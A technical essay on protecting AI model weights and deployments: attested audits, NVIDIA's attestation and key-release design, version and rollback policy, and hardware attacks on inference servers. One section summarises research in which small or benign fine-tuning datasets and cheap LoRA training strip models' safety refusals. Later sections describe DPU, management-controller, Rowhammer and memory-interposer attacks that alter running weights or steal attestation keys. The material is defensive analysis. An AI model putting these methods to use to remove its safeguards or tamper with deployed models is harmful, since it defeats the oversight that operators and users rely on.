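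Imamura's prototype didn't audit a language model, so it doesn't show what auditing one would cost. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran benchmarks on one in *Attestable Audits*, a separate work with nearly the same name. They used Llama-3.1-8B with 4-bit weights in an Amazon Nitro Enclave, a protected environment without a GPU. The model produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU server. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. They expect a version for GPUs with confidential computing to be far cheaper.

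Schnabl and colleagues needed the smaller model because the enclave had limited memory. In their design, attested hardware quantises a model and publishes the hashes of both versions, so that an audit of the small version can stand in for one of the full model. But the small version answered 51.4% of questions correctly on the MMLU benchmark and the full one 58.9%, though they also differed in how much text they could process. Proof that one model came from another therefore doesn't make their test scores interchangeable.

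### From an approved origin to a safe model

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards that earlier training put in place. The bank's tuned model may therefore be unsafe even if the base model passed its safety tests, the training data contains nothing harmful and the adapter changes little. Attested fine-tuning could help the bank support the first two points by identifying the exact base model and data, but that wouldn't show that the tuned model is safe.

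According to *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), Qi and colleagues first showed that training on Alpaca, an ordinary set of instructions and answers, makes models refuse fewer harmful requests. Ten deliberately chosen examples were enough to overcome a model's safeguards. Lermen and colleagues undid a model's safety training with LoRA for less than $200. In other experiments, training a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, led to broader misbehaviour in up to half of cases.

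A bank employee who checks fine-tuning data for dangerous content might find none, even if training on it would make the model harmful. *GradShield* (2026) describes earlier work in which 100 unusual examples from harmless datasets were enough to push a model towards harmful behaviour. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) takes harmless training examples and keeps their ordinary answers, but rewrites the instructions so that the original model tends to refuse them. It examines when a model that learns to answer these instructions also starts to comply with harmful ones.

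In the PAL\*M experiment, Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned models on a cleaned version of Alpaca, the dataset that Qi and colleagues had linked to fewer refusals. The experiment didn't test for refusals, so the tuned models may or may not have become less safe, and the evidence from the hardware would have been equally valid either way.

Knowing a model's origin is still useful. If the bank finds a problem in one week's version, it can identify the base model, data and settings behind it and find other versions that share them. Knowing the origin also makes it harder to swap in a different model, which matters because safety tests on the approved model are of little use if the server runs another one.

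To make a claim about safety, the bank has to test every tuned version and tie the results to that version's hash. PAL\*M can produce such evidence, but the experiment used MMLU, which measures knowledge rather than whether a model refuses harmful requests. The bank would have to add a test for refusals. It should also agree on the details of the test with the regulator beforehand, since small choices in an evaluation can strongly affect how safe a model appears, as *GradShield* notes.

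Even a good test of refusals could miss Red Hat's adapter, because the adapter answered ordinary questions normally, sent emails correctly, and leaked data only when a prompt contained confidential research.

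## Frequent updates and NVIDIA's key-release design

The bank in the fine-tuning example ran its model on its own servers, but a company that sells a secret model may have customers, such as hospitals or governments, that insist on running it on theirs. A contract can forbid them to copy the weights, but on an ordinary server any administrator could read the weights from memory. NVIDIA has a reference design for this case, *Deploying Proprietary Models Securely with NVIDIA Confidential Computing on Self-Hosted Virtual Machines*, last updated in June 2026. It uses key release, in which the weights arrive encrypted and only a machine whose attestation matches the model owner's policy gets the decryption key.

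Key release gives measured boot a consequence, but it also means that an ordinary software update can lock out an honest customer.

### How a server gets the key

The model provider builds the image of a confidential VM. It contains the inference server, the GPU libraries, a program that handles attestation and little else. Remote login is off. The encrypted weights can be part of the image, sit on separate storage or arrive by download after the boot. According to NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the process then runs as follows:

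1. The provider signs the image, encrypts the weights and writes the release policy. It loads the key and the policy into a key management system at the customer's site.
2. The platform operator, who runs the customer's hardware, sets up the firmware, the host and the GPU's confidential computing mode, then launches the image.
3. A verifier sends the VM an unpredictable number.
4. The VM collects evidence from the processor and the GPU, along with measurements of its own software, all bound to that number.
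5. The verifier compares the evidence with its reference values and the policy. It rejects old evidence, unexpected firmware or software, disabled security features and a GPU in the wrong state.
6. A key broker confirms who is asking and that the verifier approved the evidence. It then sends the key over a secure channel.
7. The VM decrypts the weights in protected memory, and the inference server starts accepting requests.

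The verifier needs evidence from both the CPU and the GPU. Intel describes the combined check as more secure than checking the GPU alone. If a genuine GPU in the right mode were attached to an ordinary VM, for example, the host could read the weights before they reached the GPU.

Encryption hides the weights but doesn't always reveal changes to them. The cipher in Tinfoil's Modelwrap, for example, does not. In NVIDIA's design, the provider registers a hash for each encrypted model. This protects the weights only if the measured software in the VM checks the file against the hash before using the file.

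### What NVIDIA says the design doesn't cover

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* names several dangers that remain:

- a malicious VM image from the model provider
- flaws in the inference code inside the VM
- an application that logs prompts or answers
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key-release service
- side channels and physical attacks
- denial of service, since the operator can switch the machine off, block its network or refuse to launch the VM

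The customer bears the risk of a malicious image because it sends confidential data into a VM that another company built and that the customer's own staff can't log in to. NVIDIA suggests that deployments with high security needs may call for a source code review, an outside audit or evidence of a reproducible build.

The provider bears most of the risk from a compromised key-release administrator, who could approve an image that copies out the weights. In NVIDIA's sequence, the key management system is at the customer's site but must protect the weights from the customer's staff. NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* addresses this by giving the provider control of the policy for model keys, while the customer controls the infrastructure. This works only if nobody at the customer can change that policy or add a measurement to the approved list.

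### One new driver

Suppose the provider puts a newer NVIDIA driver in the image and changes nothing else. The host has no NVIDIA driver in this design, so the image holds the only copy.

The operator launches the new image, which boots normally because measured boot doesn't block anything. But the boot chain measures the driver, so the VM reports a measurement that the verifier doesn't recognise. The verifier rejects it and gives the reason, and the broker withholds the key. The operator has a healthy VM but can't decrypt the model weights. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* warns that changing the bootloader, the kernel, the inference server or any setting that the policy covers has the same result.

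The new driver also affects the GPU's evidence. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) explains that the GPU's report identifies the driver and the video BIOS. The verifier then has to fetch NVIDIA's reference integrity manifests for those versions. A driver update therefore requires new reference values from both the provider, for the image, and NVIDIA, for the GPU. At a site without an internet connection, the operator has to store NVIDIA's manifests in advance. Otherwise, the VM gets no key even after the provider has approved the image.

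NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* requires recording the new measurements, approving the policy change and keeping the old values in case the operator has to go back, all before the new image gets a key. NVIDIA's *Appendix E. Failure Modes and Acceptance Tests* adds tests with a harmless sample key to check that an approved VM receives it and that a VM with an altered image or launch setting does not.

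VMs that are already running are unaffected because they got their keys at startup, so the operator can keep them running until the approval arrives. The greater danger is an unplanned failure. If the operator updates the server's firmware one evening and restarts the machine, the evidence may no longer match the reference values, in which case the service stays down until someone with authority over those values responds.

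A broker at least makes recovery possible. Some systems instead derive a key from the machine and its software. Internet Computer's *Trusted Execution Environments*, the documentation of a blockchain network, describes keys that AMD's hardware derives from the chip's identifier and the VM's launch measurement. If the software changes, the hardware derives a different key, which can't decrypt the old data. With NVIDIA's design, the model provider can approve the new measurement and have the broker release the same key.

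### 480 reference values or 20

One approval is manageable, but versions multiply. Suppose a provider supports 3 versions of the firmware, 4 of the kernel, 5 of the inference server and 8 of the model. If a single measurement covers all four stages, the verifier needs a reference value for every combination it might meet. If it compares each stage with a separate list, it needs one value for each version:

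```
judged together:     3 × 4 × 5 × 8  =  480
judged separately:   3 + 4 + 5 + 8  =   20
```

A sixth version of the inference server would add 3 × 4 × 8 = 96 values to the combined list but only one to the separate lists. Hardware settings can multiply the total again. NVIDIA's tests check that a VM with the wrong number or type of virtual processors doesn't get the key, so supporting two sizes of VM could double the combined list for the current five versions from 480 values to 960.

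NVIDIA's documents show how quickly the number of versions grows. The design for self-hosted VMs lists the QEMU hypervisor at version 9.2.1 and virtual firmware from August 2024. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* covers a related design that runs the same kind of workload under Kubernetes, software that manages containers across many machines. It lists QEMU 10.1 and virtual firmware from November 2025. A provider that supports both designs therefore starts with two versions of QEMU and two of the firmware.

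A verifier can judge stages separately only if it sees a separate hash for each one, from a log or from several registers. SEV-SNP provides a single launch measurement, so a verifier has to judge all the stages it covers together. The processor and the GPU already report separately, and verification software can check them separately. Red Hat's *Chapter 3. Configure*, from the documentation for its version of the open-source verifier Trustee, describes one policy for the processor, another for the GPU, a store of reference values and a fourth file that governs access to keys.

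#### What separate lists lose

A verifier that uses separate lists will accept combinations that nobody has tested. If the provider tested 30 of the 480 combinations, a verifier with four short lists would also accept the other 450. Most of them probably work, but a hostile operator can choose among them. The operator can run the oldest permitted version at every stage and look for a flaw that appears only when those versions run together.

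Suppose firmware version 1 has a weakness that kernels 3 and 4 work around but kernels 1 and 2 don't. All of these versions are on the lists, so the verifier accepts firmware 1 with kernel 1. The provider can add a rule that firmware 1 may run only with kernel 3 or later. This rule removes 1 × 2 × 5 × 8 = 80 combinations and leaves 400. The lists stay short, but the provider has to know about the problem before it can write the rule.

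Separate lists also don't change the rule that one bad entry in a measured boot discredits all the entries after it.

The provider can avoid much of the growth by keeping the weights out of the image. In NVIDIA's design, a model can have its own digest and key. The verifier then needs 3 × 4 × 5 = 60 launch measurements and 8 model entries, or 68 in total. Each weekly adapter would add its own entry without multiplying the launch measurements, provided that the VM checks the adapter before loading it.

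### Approving updates with less work

Providers have four main ways to reduce the burden, and they solve different problems.

| Remedy | What happens when a new driver arrives | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Signed policy in place of fixed hashes | The verifier accepts the driver if the right key signed it and the version is recent enough | A thief with the signing key can get any software accepted |
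| Reproducible build | The approver rebuilds the image and knows its measurement before any server runs it | Someone still has to judge the change |
| Transparency log | The verifier accepts the image if the supplier has logged it | A bad release gets keys until somebody notices |
| Staged rollout with two approved versions | Old and new images both get keys while the operator moves its servers | An attacker can still use flaws in the old version |

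Signed policies save the most work, and NVIDIA's GPU manifests are already close to that design. According to Red Hat's *Chapter 1. Discover*, NVIDIA maintains the values in these manifests, so the model provider doesn't have to collect them. In the Kubernetes design, the provider also signs the container image. If a measured program in the VM checks that signature, the container can change without changing the launch measurement. The measurement still has to cover that program and the public key it uses, much as Tinfoil's measurement covers both the disk check and the root hash.

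A reproducible build lets the provider register the new measurement before the rollout and lets the customer confirm it independently, though it doesn't shorten the list. This works only for the open parts. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security analysis of NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, finds that most of the system's components are closed, either inside the chip or available only as compiled programs.

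A transparency log helps the customer more than the provider, because the provider already decides which images get the key, while the customer may fear a special image built to read the customer's data.

Keeping both the old and new versions approved during an update prevents an outage. The provider approves the new image, and the operator moves a few servers to it, watches them for a while and then moves the rest. The provider then removes the old image from the approved list. If the provider never allows more than two versions of any stage, four stages produce at most 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, or 8 values if each stage is listed separately. Removing old images promptly keeps the list short and protects the weights from rollback.

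### Rollback and minimum versions

Suppose the inference server in January's image has a flaw that lets a specially written request run code inside the VM. The provider fixes it in March and approves a new image, but leaves January's measurement on the list so the customer can roll back if necessary. A dishonest operator that kept the old image can then launch it, pass attestation, receive the key and send the request. The injected code copies out the weights.

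Every check gives the correct result in this attack. The hardware is genuine, the image is the one the provider built, and the evidence is seconds old. The unpredictable number in the protocol shows that the evidence is recent, but outdated software can still produce recent evidence.

NVIDIA's instruction to preserve rollback values is therefore useful for a few days but dangerous after that. The provider could keep a record of the old measurement but revoke its approval, and approve it again only in an emergency.

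Removing each flawed version individually has the same drawback as Secure Boot's revoked list, which grows with every discovery. A minimum version number, like the one that newer shims enforce, does the same work with one value. Every release carries a security version inside its signed or measured part, and the checker applies a simple rule:

```
accept the release only if   release's version ≥ minimum
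the minimum may rise but never fall
```

If January's image has security version 6 and March's has 7, the provider raises the minimum to 7 after rolling out March's image. January's image and all earlier ones then fail the check, even those the provider has forgotten about. The security version should rise only for security fixes. If it rose with every release, an operator could never return to last week's image after an ordinary bug.

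The minimum must be stored where an attacker can't reset it. On a single device, makers can keep it in one-time fuses or a TPM counter, both of which work without a network connection and survive a complete reinstallation. With key release, the verifier can hold the minimum for every server instead. But an operator who restored the verifier from an old backup would also restore the old minimum. The verifier should therefore tie its policy to a hardware counter as well, especially when it runs at the customer's site.

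The lower layers already have some of this protection. AMD's and Intel's attestation reports include security versions for the processor's firmware, so a verifier can require a minimum version. NVIDIA added firmware revocation to its GPUs in the generations before Hopper. For the provider's own image, NVIDIA's change-control table calls for new measurements and the retirement of old keys but not for a counter or minimum version, so the provider has to add one to its policy.

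Retiring a key stops the broker from releasing it again, but an attacker who has already extracted the January key can always use it to decrypt any copy of the January file.

### Security patches that wait for approval

Raising the minimum version quickly is good security only if a fixed version is ready. Suppose a serious flaw in the inference server becomes public along with a fix. The provider still has to rebuild the image, test it, record the measurement and get the policy change approved. If this takes ten days, the provider must either let vulnerable servers keep getting the key during that time or disable the key and cut off its customers.

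The customer can't install the fix itself, because the provider builds the image and a modified one would get no key. The operator can install a fix to the server's firmware, but the server may then fail attestation until the key-release authority updates its reference values, so each company can delay the other's patches.

A server that stays on an approved version can still fail its next attestation. The verifier relies on certificates and revocation data from the chip makers, and NVIDIA's tests require it to refuse if these have expired or are missing. The server can also fail if a chip maker withdraws trust in its firmware version.

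Stricter security requirements make approval slower. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) draws on a RAND report that sets five security levels for model weights. At the top two levels, which RAND recommends for models with dangerous capabilities, the code in the protected environment has to be prespecified, audited and signed. Auditing the whole image after every fix could easily take longer than the ten days in the example. A provider could audit the image once and then review only the changes, which is much easier if the image is small and the build is reproducible.

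The platform can also slow updates. On an AMD server with Ubuntu 24.04, the standard packages lack some of the host software that confidential VMs need, so NVIDIA tells operators to build it from source. They then have to watch for security fixes and rebuild the software themselves. More recent Ubuntu releases include it.

For emergencies, NVIDIA's *Appendix D. Lifecycle and Change Control* for Kubernetes requires a record of who disabled key release, why, what this affected and how recovery will be approved, but it has no fast route for approving an urgent fix. A provider could create one by agreeing in advance which tests an urgent image must pass and which two people can approve it, then doing a full review afterwards.

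Disabling the key also takes effect late, because in NVIDIA's test the model fails to decrypt at the next startup. A server that started on Sunday already has the decrypted weights in memory and can keep running the flawed software all week unless something stops it.

### EnclaveX and the time a check takes

The automatic part of key release takes about a second. Schambach and colleagues measured an average of 1.1611 seconds over 100 runs to attest the VM and the GPU in EnclaveX, a research system that combines Intel's confidential VMs with an NVIDIA H200 GPU.

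EnclaveX adds a separate check on the application. A Kubernetes administrator can normally run commands inside a confidential VM, and could use them to take a key the VM has received. NVIDIA's Kubernetes design blocks such commands, while EnclaveX releases the key only to the application. A kernel module, itself covered by the VM's boot measurement, hashes the application and signs the result. A separate service then compares the hash with the user's policy. The check added 0.0147 seconds, or about 1.27%, bringing the total to 1.1758 seconds.

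These times are close to a best case. The VM and the verifier shared one machine, so the measurements include no network delay, and the certificates were already stored locally. The Intel processor was a pre-production model whose signature the standard software couldn't verify, so the researchers skipped that check. They also skipped the GPU measurements that their verifier didn't recognise, and they installed the module's signing key by hand. The test application did nothing except exit. The time for the application check varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.1508 seconds, about ten times the average.

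Even if attestation took ten times as long in a real deployment, it would add about 12 seconds to startup, which may already take minutes for a large model. A provider could repeat it every hour with little overhead. Approving a new version takes far longer because people have to decide whether it is acceptable.

Confidential mode added more overhead than attestation did. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on Triton, throughput was 35.0% to 62.8% lower than on an ordinary VM, and the reduction was smaller for larger batches. EnclaveX itself added no measurable slowdown. The reduction is much larger than NVIDIA reported for the far bigger Qwen model on newer GPUs. Both results can be right, because a small model spends a larger share of its time moving data between the processor and the GPU, and confidential mode encrypts that data.

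### The Weight Custody Manifest

Each provider currently has to write its release conditions for a particular verifier and key broker. In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released a proposed common format, the Weight Custody Manifest. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes it as a developer preview, with a specification, a Python toolkit and 91 public tests. The model's builder signs the conditions under which a machine may decrypt the weights, and can later withdraw access if the conditions change.

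The exchange resembles NVIDIA's. The workload asks a key broker for a single-use challenge, then returns attestation evidence that ties together the challenge, the workload's measurement and a fresh public key. If the certificates, signatures and revocation status pass the broker's checks, the broker encrypts the model key so that only that workload can decrypt it. An operator who intercepts the message therefore can't use it on another machine.

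OPAQUE says it ran this exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on AMD and Intel servers at Azure and Google Cloud. It also reports that two independent builds of the toolkit matched across 5,948 files, which is good evidence that the toolkit is reproducible.

The public tests show only that the program follows its own rules, such as refusing a reused challenge. The demonstration runs the broker and the workload in one ordinary Python process, with invented evidence and a placeholder key. The 91 tests use artificial root certificates and skip the cryptographic check of the GPU. A builder still has to test real attestation on the type of server it plans to use, including on a server that should fail attestation. The broker also cannot tell when a signature was made with a key that somebody physically extracted from a chip.

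A common format could make approval easier if several verifiers adopted it, since a builder could sign one set of conditions for all its customers. It wouldn't reduce the work of deciding which versions belong in those conditions.

### Microsoft's guidance for machines at the edge

Access is hardest to withdraw from machines that are rarely online. Microsoft's *How to secure edge AI in customer-owned environments* (4 September 2026) covers AI that runs near the source of its data, in places such as factories, hospitals, shops and vehicles. The customer owns these machines, and attackers may gain physical access to them.

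Microsoft wants the verifier to check two things before it releases weights, keys or data. Attestation shows whether the machine and its software are acceptable. Provenance, meaning signed evidence of where a file came from and how it was built, shows whether the model and other components are. The policy has to require both, because an approved machine can load a poisoned model and a compromised machine can run a genuine one. Microsoft also treats the system that built a component as another machine to attest, and follows the chain back until it reaches hardware that the verifier accepts. PAL\*M's records of fine-tuning are one example of such evidence.

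Updates should come only from a trusted build system. If a technician installs a different driver at the factory, the machine's measurement no longer matches the approved baseline, which stays unchanged. Keeping the baseline fixed avoids the weakness of Google's integrity monitoring, which takes its baseline from a machine's first start.

To handle changes after startup, Microsoft recommends releasing the key on a renewable lease. The machine must periodically present fresh evidence, and the lease ends if that evidence no longer matches the approved state. This would address the case of the server that started on Sunday and kept its key all week.

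Microsoft doesn't recommend a length for the lease. With a 24-hour lease, a connected server would lose access within a day of the provider withdrawing its approval. But a factory whose connection failed for two days would also lose access to its model, even though nothing was wrong with the model. A 30-day lease would keep the factory running, but it would also let a withdrawn version run for up to 30 days.

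A disconnected site can't receive revocations, so Microsoft says the site has to verify and enforce the policy locally. If its hardware can't protect the assets and supply acceptable evidence, the site should postpone risky operations or verify again before starting them. A local verifier can still apply the last minimum version it received, and a hardware counter can stop anyone from lowering that minimum. To end a lease on time, the measured software must also erase the key and the decrypted weights, and it must rely on a clock that the customer can't turn back.

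## Attacks from beneath the chain: controllers, memory and chips

A server on a renewable lease has to keep presenting fresh evidence, but most of the hashes in that evidence describe software as it was when it loaded. In October 2026, researchers at the firmware security company Eclypsium demonstrated an attack that happens after the model has loaded. They used a compromised device inside the server to change a running model's weights in memory, which changed its answers.

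### Eclypsium's demonstration

The compromised device was a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. *Bootkit-in-front-of-a-bootkit*, a conference talk by Lyakhov and Michael of Eclypsium, explains that DPUs have become common in AI data centres. They take over networking, encryption and security work from the server's main processor.

Eclypsium used an NVIDIA computing platform for the demonstration, and its announcement, *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), describes NVIDIA as a partner. The fullest public account of the conditions and results is a CNN report carried by Scripps News. The attacker generally needs to be on a network with access to the DPU or to the server's management controller (BMC), a small computer that controls the machine independently of its operating system. Certain security settings also have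 to be off. An attacker who controls the DPU can then read and modify code and data in the server's memory. The attack takes less than a minute, and the person using the model sees no sign of it.

In one test described by CNN, the altered weights made the model assign a much higher probability to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, the model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

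The report gives no figures for either test and no information on whether the model's other answers got worse. A crude change to the weights would probably damage many answers, and the operator might notice. A precise change is harder to make but still possible. Red Hat's malicious adapter took about six minutes to train, and an attacker who had a copy of the model could prepare a similar change in advance.

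Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes a less conspicuous scenario from Eclypsium's report. An altered coding model could weaken certificate checks, choose an unsafe software library or write a particular kind of insecure code. Programmers might then copy the flaw into other systems, where it would remain after the server returned to clean weights.

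Eclypsium sells products that protect firmware, so it has an interest in the result, but two independent hardware experts reviewed the findings for CNN and found them credible. One of them, Joe FitzPatrick, said the attacks were fundamentally the same as other attacks that use a device's direct access to memory.

NVIDIA told CNN that it had found nothing in the "hypothetical scenarios" that the industry didn't already know, and that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium says the effectiveness of these protections depends on how operators configure and use them. The practical risk therefore depends on how many AI servers run with the relevant settings off, and there appears to be no public count.

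### How a network card can reach the model

Network cards, disks and GPUs read and write main memory themselves, a method called direct memory access (DMA). They transfer so much data that the main processor would have little time for anything else if it had to copy every byte.

The kernel stops one program on the main processor from reading another's memory, but this protection does not cover devices. Separate hardware, the input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), limits which memory a device can reach. The kernel gives the IOMMU a table of the memory pages each device may use, and the IOMMU blocks requests for any others. If the IOMMU is off, or if the table permits too much, a compromised DPU can reach memory unrelated to networking.

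CNN doesn't identify which settings have to be off, or whether the altered weights were in main memory or on the GPU. Either location would be exposed to some degree, because weights usually pass through main memory on their way to the GPU, and the programs that control the GPU stay in main memory. A device with unrestricted access to that memory could change the weights in transit or the code that handles them.

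### Why the boot record stays the same

In the earlier example of a measured boot, the TPM register ended at R3 after the driver loaded. The register changes only when software sends the TPM another hash or the machine restarts, so it stays at R3 when a DPU writes to memory. If a verifier then sends a new random number and asks for fresh evidence, the TPM signs the same R3. The signature is valid and the record of the boot is accurate, but the evidence doesn't show that memory has changed.

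The other checks on the server miss the change for similar reasons.

| Check | What it examines | Result after the weights change in memory |
|---|---|---|
| Secure Boot | The bootloader, before it runs | Still passes |
| Model signature | The model's files on disk | Still passes |
| dm-verity | Each block as the kernel reads it from disk | Reports no error |
| IMA | Files as programs open them | Adds nothing to the log |
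| Fresh attestation | The recorded boot measurements | Still matches the reference values |
| New hash of the weights in memory | The copy the model is using | Differs from the approved hash |

All but the last of these checks depend on memory staying as the approved software left it. An operator who suspects a problem might restart the server, which would load clean weights from the disk but destroy the evidence. If the attacker still controlled the DPU, the attack could begin again.

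Measured boot can still help before the attack. On many Linux servers, the boot log includes the kernel's command line, which can contain the IOMMU settings, so a verifier can refuse to release a key to a server that starts with the IOMMU off. The firmware also has to restrict devices' access to memory before the kernel takes over, because a device with unrestricted access during startup could alter the kernel.

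### When the DPU vouches for the server

Some operators give the DPU a central role in security because it is separate from the server's operating system. NVIDIA recommends its BlueField DPUs for this purpose, arguing that monitoring and policy enforcement on the DPU continue to work even if the host is compromised, and that attackers therefore can't tamper with the policies.

Armada's *Secure and Measured Boot* describes a product that uses NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU as the root of trust for the whole server. The DPU validates the server's firmware, operating system image and network configuration before letting the server join the data centre.

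The DPU has its own chain of trust, which NVIDIA says starts from a key hash in the chip's fuses. The design is the same as on a server's main board and is open to the same kind of failure. Lyakhov and Michael bypassed UEFI Secure Boot on the BlueField-3 and used the bypass to build what they call the first known DPU bootkit. From there they launched a DMA attack on the host.

NVIDIA's argument covers an attacker who starts on the host and tries to reach the DPU, but not one who already controls the DPU. In Armada's design, such an attacker could approve an altered server or misreport its measurements. Separation also makes the intrusion harder to find, since security software on the host can't inspect the DPU's memory.

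It would be safer if the DPU attested to its own firmware before anyone relied on its check of the server. But this protects against a bootkit only if the measurement comes from code that runs before the flaw takes effect. Otherwise, the bootkit could supply the expected hash.

### Supermicro's management controllers

The other entry point in Eclypsium's attack is the management controller. Administrators use it to remotely switch on a server, install an operating system or repair a machine that won't start. It therefore has extensive power over the server and often its own network connection.

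In a test, NVIDIA's security team gained full control of a server's management controller, then used its remote console to get into the host's operating system without a password. Secure Boot was off on that server. If it had been on, the team could have turned it off through the controller, unless the UEFI settings had a password. The server would still appear to start normally to a local owner, but a remote verifier could detect the change because the TPM records the Secure Boot configuration during a measured boot.

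Malicious firmware on the controller is more serious because reinstalling the server's operating system does not remove it. Controllers therefore check a signature before they accept new firmware. In September 2025 the firmware security company Binarly reported two flaws in this check on server boards from Supermicro, a large manufacturer of AI servers.

A Supermicro controller used a table to find the parts of a firmware image that the signature covered, and it read that table from the image it was checking. An attacker could therefore change the table along with the firmware, so that the controller hashed genuine bytes, correctly verified the real signature over them, and then installed malicious bytes.

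NVIDIA's security team had found an earlier version of the problem, which Supermicro fixed in January 2025. Binarly found a way around that fix (CVE-2025-7937) and a second flaw involving a different table (CVE-2025-6198). According to Binarly, the second flaw also let attackers bypass the hardware root of trust that Supermicro had built into the controller. Both attacks require administrator access to the controller, so they mainly help an intruder stay hidden after breaking in.

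The mistake was to rely on an untrusted file to identify its own signed parts. OpenSSF Model Signing avoids this by signing the list of files.

A host's measured boot often leaves out the controller's firmware, so the evidence that a model owner examines may not show that the controller has been altered. Scripps News reports that in the summer of 2026 the researcher HD Moore disclosed several more vulnerabilities in management controllers that give access to the kind of hardware Eclypsium attacked.

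### Flipping bits in GPU memory

An attacker can also change weights without writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. Accessing the same rows very often can disturb the charge in a neighbouring row enough to turn a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. This effect, called Rowhammer, was known in ordinary computer memory for years before anyone showed it on an NVIDIA GPU.

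Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto demonstrated the GPUHammer attack in 2025. Eclypsium's *GPUHammer Vulnerability* notes that they flipped bits on the NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU also found in servers. The attacker needs only permission to run a program on the same GPU, not access to the model's files or memory. A cloud provider grants this permission when it lets several customers take turns on one GPU.

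*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) reports the best-known result, in which flipping a single bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The test used image classifiers that choose among 1,000 categories, so 0.1% is equivalent to random guessing.

One bit can do so much damage because of the way computers store weights. A 16-bit floating-point number (FP16) has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the remaining digits. The exponent sets the scale of the number. Take a weight of about 0.05 and flip the first bit of its exponent:

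```
exponent bits 01010:   1.6 × 2^−5   =  0.05
exponent bits 11010:   1.6 × 2^11   =  3,276.8
```

The first exponent bit is worth 16, so the flip multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536. The model multiplies its intermediate results by this weight, so the error can overwhelm everything calculated afterwards. Flipping the last of the ten digit bits would change the same weight by less than 0.1%, which would probably make no visible difference.

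GPUHammer is better suited to sabotage than to the kind of manipulation Eclypsium demonstrated. Making a language model give one particular wrong answer would require many changes in exactly the right places. The attacker can flip only bits that happen to be weak, and GPUHammer reports just eight flips on an A6000. Users would soon notice a classifier that guesses at random.

The result also depends on the GPU and its settings. The A6000 uses GDDR6 memory, and the researchers had error correction switched off, the default on that model. They saw no flips on an A100, a data-centre GPU with a different type of memory, but another access pattern might still cause them.

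#### From one flipped bit to the whole server

GPUBreach, which researchers at the same university presented in 2026, flips bits in the GPU's page tables rather than in the weights. These tables determine which memory each program can use. A corrupted entry can give an ordinary program access to the page tables, which lets it read or write any other program's GPU memory. The attacker can then replace weights at will and is no longer limited to flipping weak bits.

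The researchers tested the attack on the A6000 and extended it to the host. The IOMMU stopped the GPU from reaching arbitrary main memory, but NVIDIA's driver has to share some memory with the GPU. The researchers corrupted data in that shared memory to exploit flaws in the driver and gain administrator rights on the server.

GPUHammer breaks the assumption that a program can change only the memory it writes to. GPUBreach breaks a second assumption, that data in the driver's shared memory can be trusted because only the driver and a well-behaved GPU use it. This attack succeeded even though the IOMMU worked correctly, so turning the IOMMU on is necessary but not enough.

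### Attackers who can touch the hardware

Confidential VMs protect memory from the host's software and devices, but chip makers generally exclude physical attacks from their guarantees. Three results from 2025 suggest that people with modest budgets can carry out such attacks.

All three rely on an interposer, a small circuit board between a memory module and the server's main board. In Battering RAM, from researchers at KU Leuven and other universities, the interposer cost about $50 and worked with older DDR4 memory. It behaved normally during startup, which let it pass the processor's memory checks, and later redirected access to protected addresses. The same gap between check and use affects model files on disk.

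WireTap and TEE.fail use the interposer to watch the data. The processor encrypts everything it writes to memory, but on current server chips, the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted value. An observer who sees a value repeat can infer something about the underlying data. WireTap used this to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor with DDR4 memory. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, TEE.fail extended the method to DDR5, which current confidential VMs use.

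A stolen attestation key is worse than one compromised server, because the thief can impersonate an approved confidential VM. A model owner would then send the decryption key to an ordinary machine, where the thief could copy the weights.

The GPU doesn't prevent an attack that makes its host machine pass attestation falsely. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that NVIDIA's confidential mode depends on a confidential VM on the main processor. A genuine GPU attached to a falsely attested machine can therefore produce a genuine report of its own. *TEE.fail* also demonstrated this weakness.

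The assumption that failed is that anyone with physical access to the server is honest or closely watched. It is more reasonable in a guarded data centre than in the factories, hospitals and shops covered by Microsoft's guidance for edge AI. It is least reasonable when a model owner wants to protect weights from the customer who houses the machine. Apple keeps a ledger of approved hardware and requires two roots of trust, both of which make a stolen key less useful.

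The fuses below the attestation keys hold the hash that starts a DPU's chain of trust and, on NVIDIA's GPUs, the private key that signs attestation reports. An attacker who changed a DPU's hash could get the chip to accept their firmware as genuine, and one who read a GPU's private key could make other hardware impersonate that GPU. A software update can't replace a fused key, so the remedy is to stop trusting the affected chip. If the attack works on every chip of the same design, the operator may have to stop trusting all of them.

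### Which defences stop which attack

None of the usual defences covers all these attacks.

| Defence | Compromised DPU | Rowhammer on the GPU | Interposer on main memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOMMU | Blocks access outside the permitted pages | No effect on the flips | No effect |
| Error correction | No effect | Corrects single flips and detects most others | No effect |
| Confidential VM and GPU | Blocks access to protected memory | Not a complete defence | Vulnerable to key theft |
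| Repeated hashing of weights | Detects a lasting change to the weights | Detects a lasting change to the weights | No effect on key theft |

#### Restricting device access

The IOMMU is the most direct defense against Eclypsium's attack, and nearly every modern server has one. Operators may turn it off or relax it because it can interfere with direct transfers between devices, which AI servers use to move weights and intermediate results quickly. The strictest setting gives each device access only to the memory pages it needs at that moment and revokes that access afterwards.

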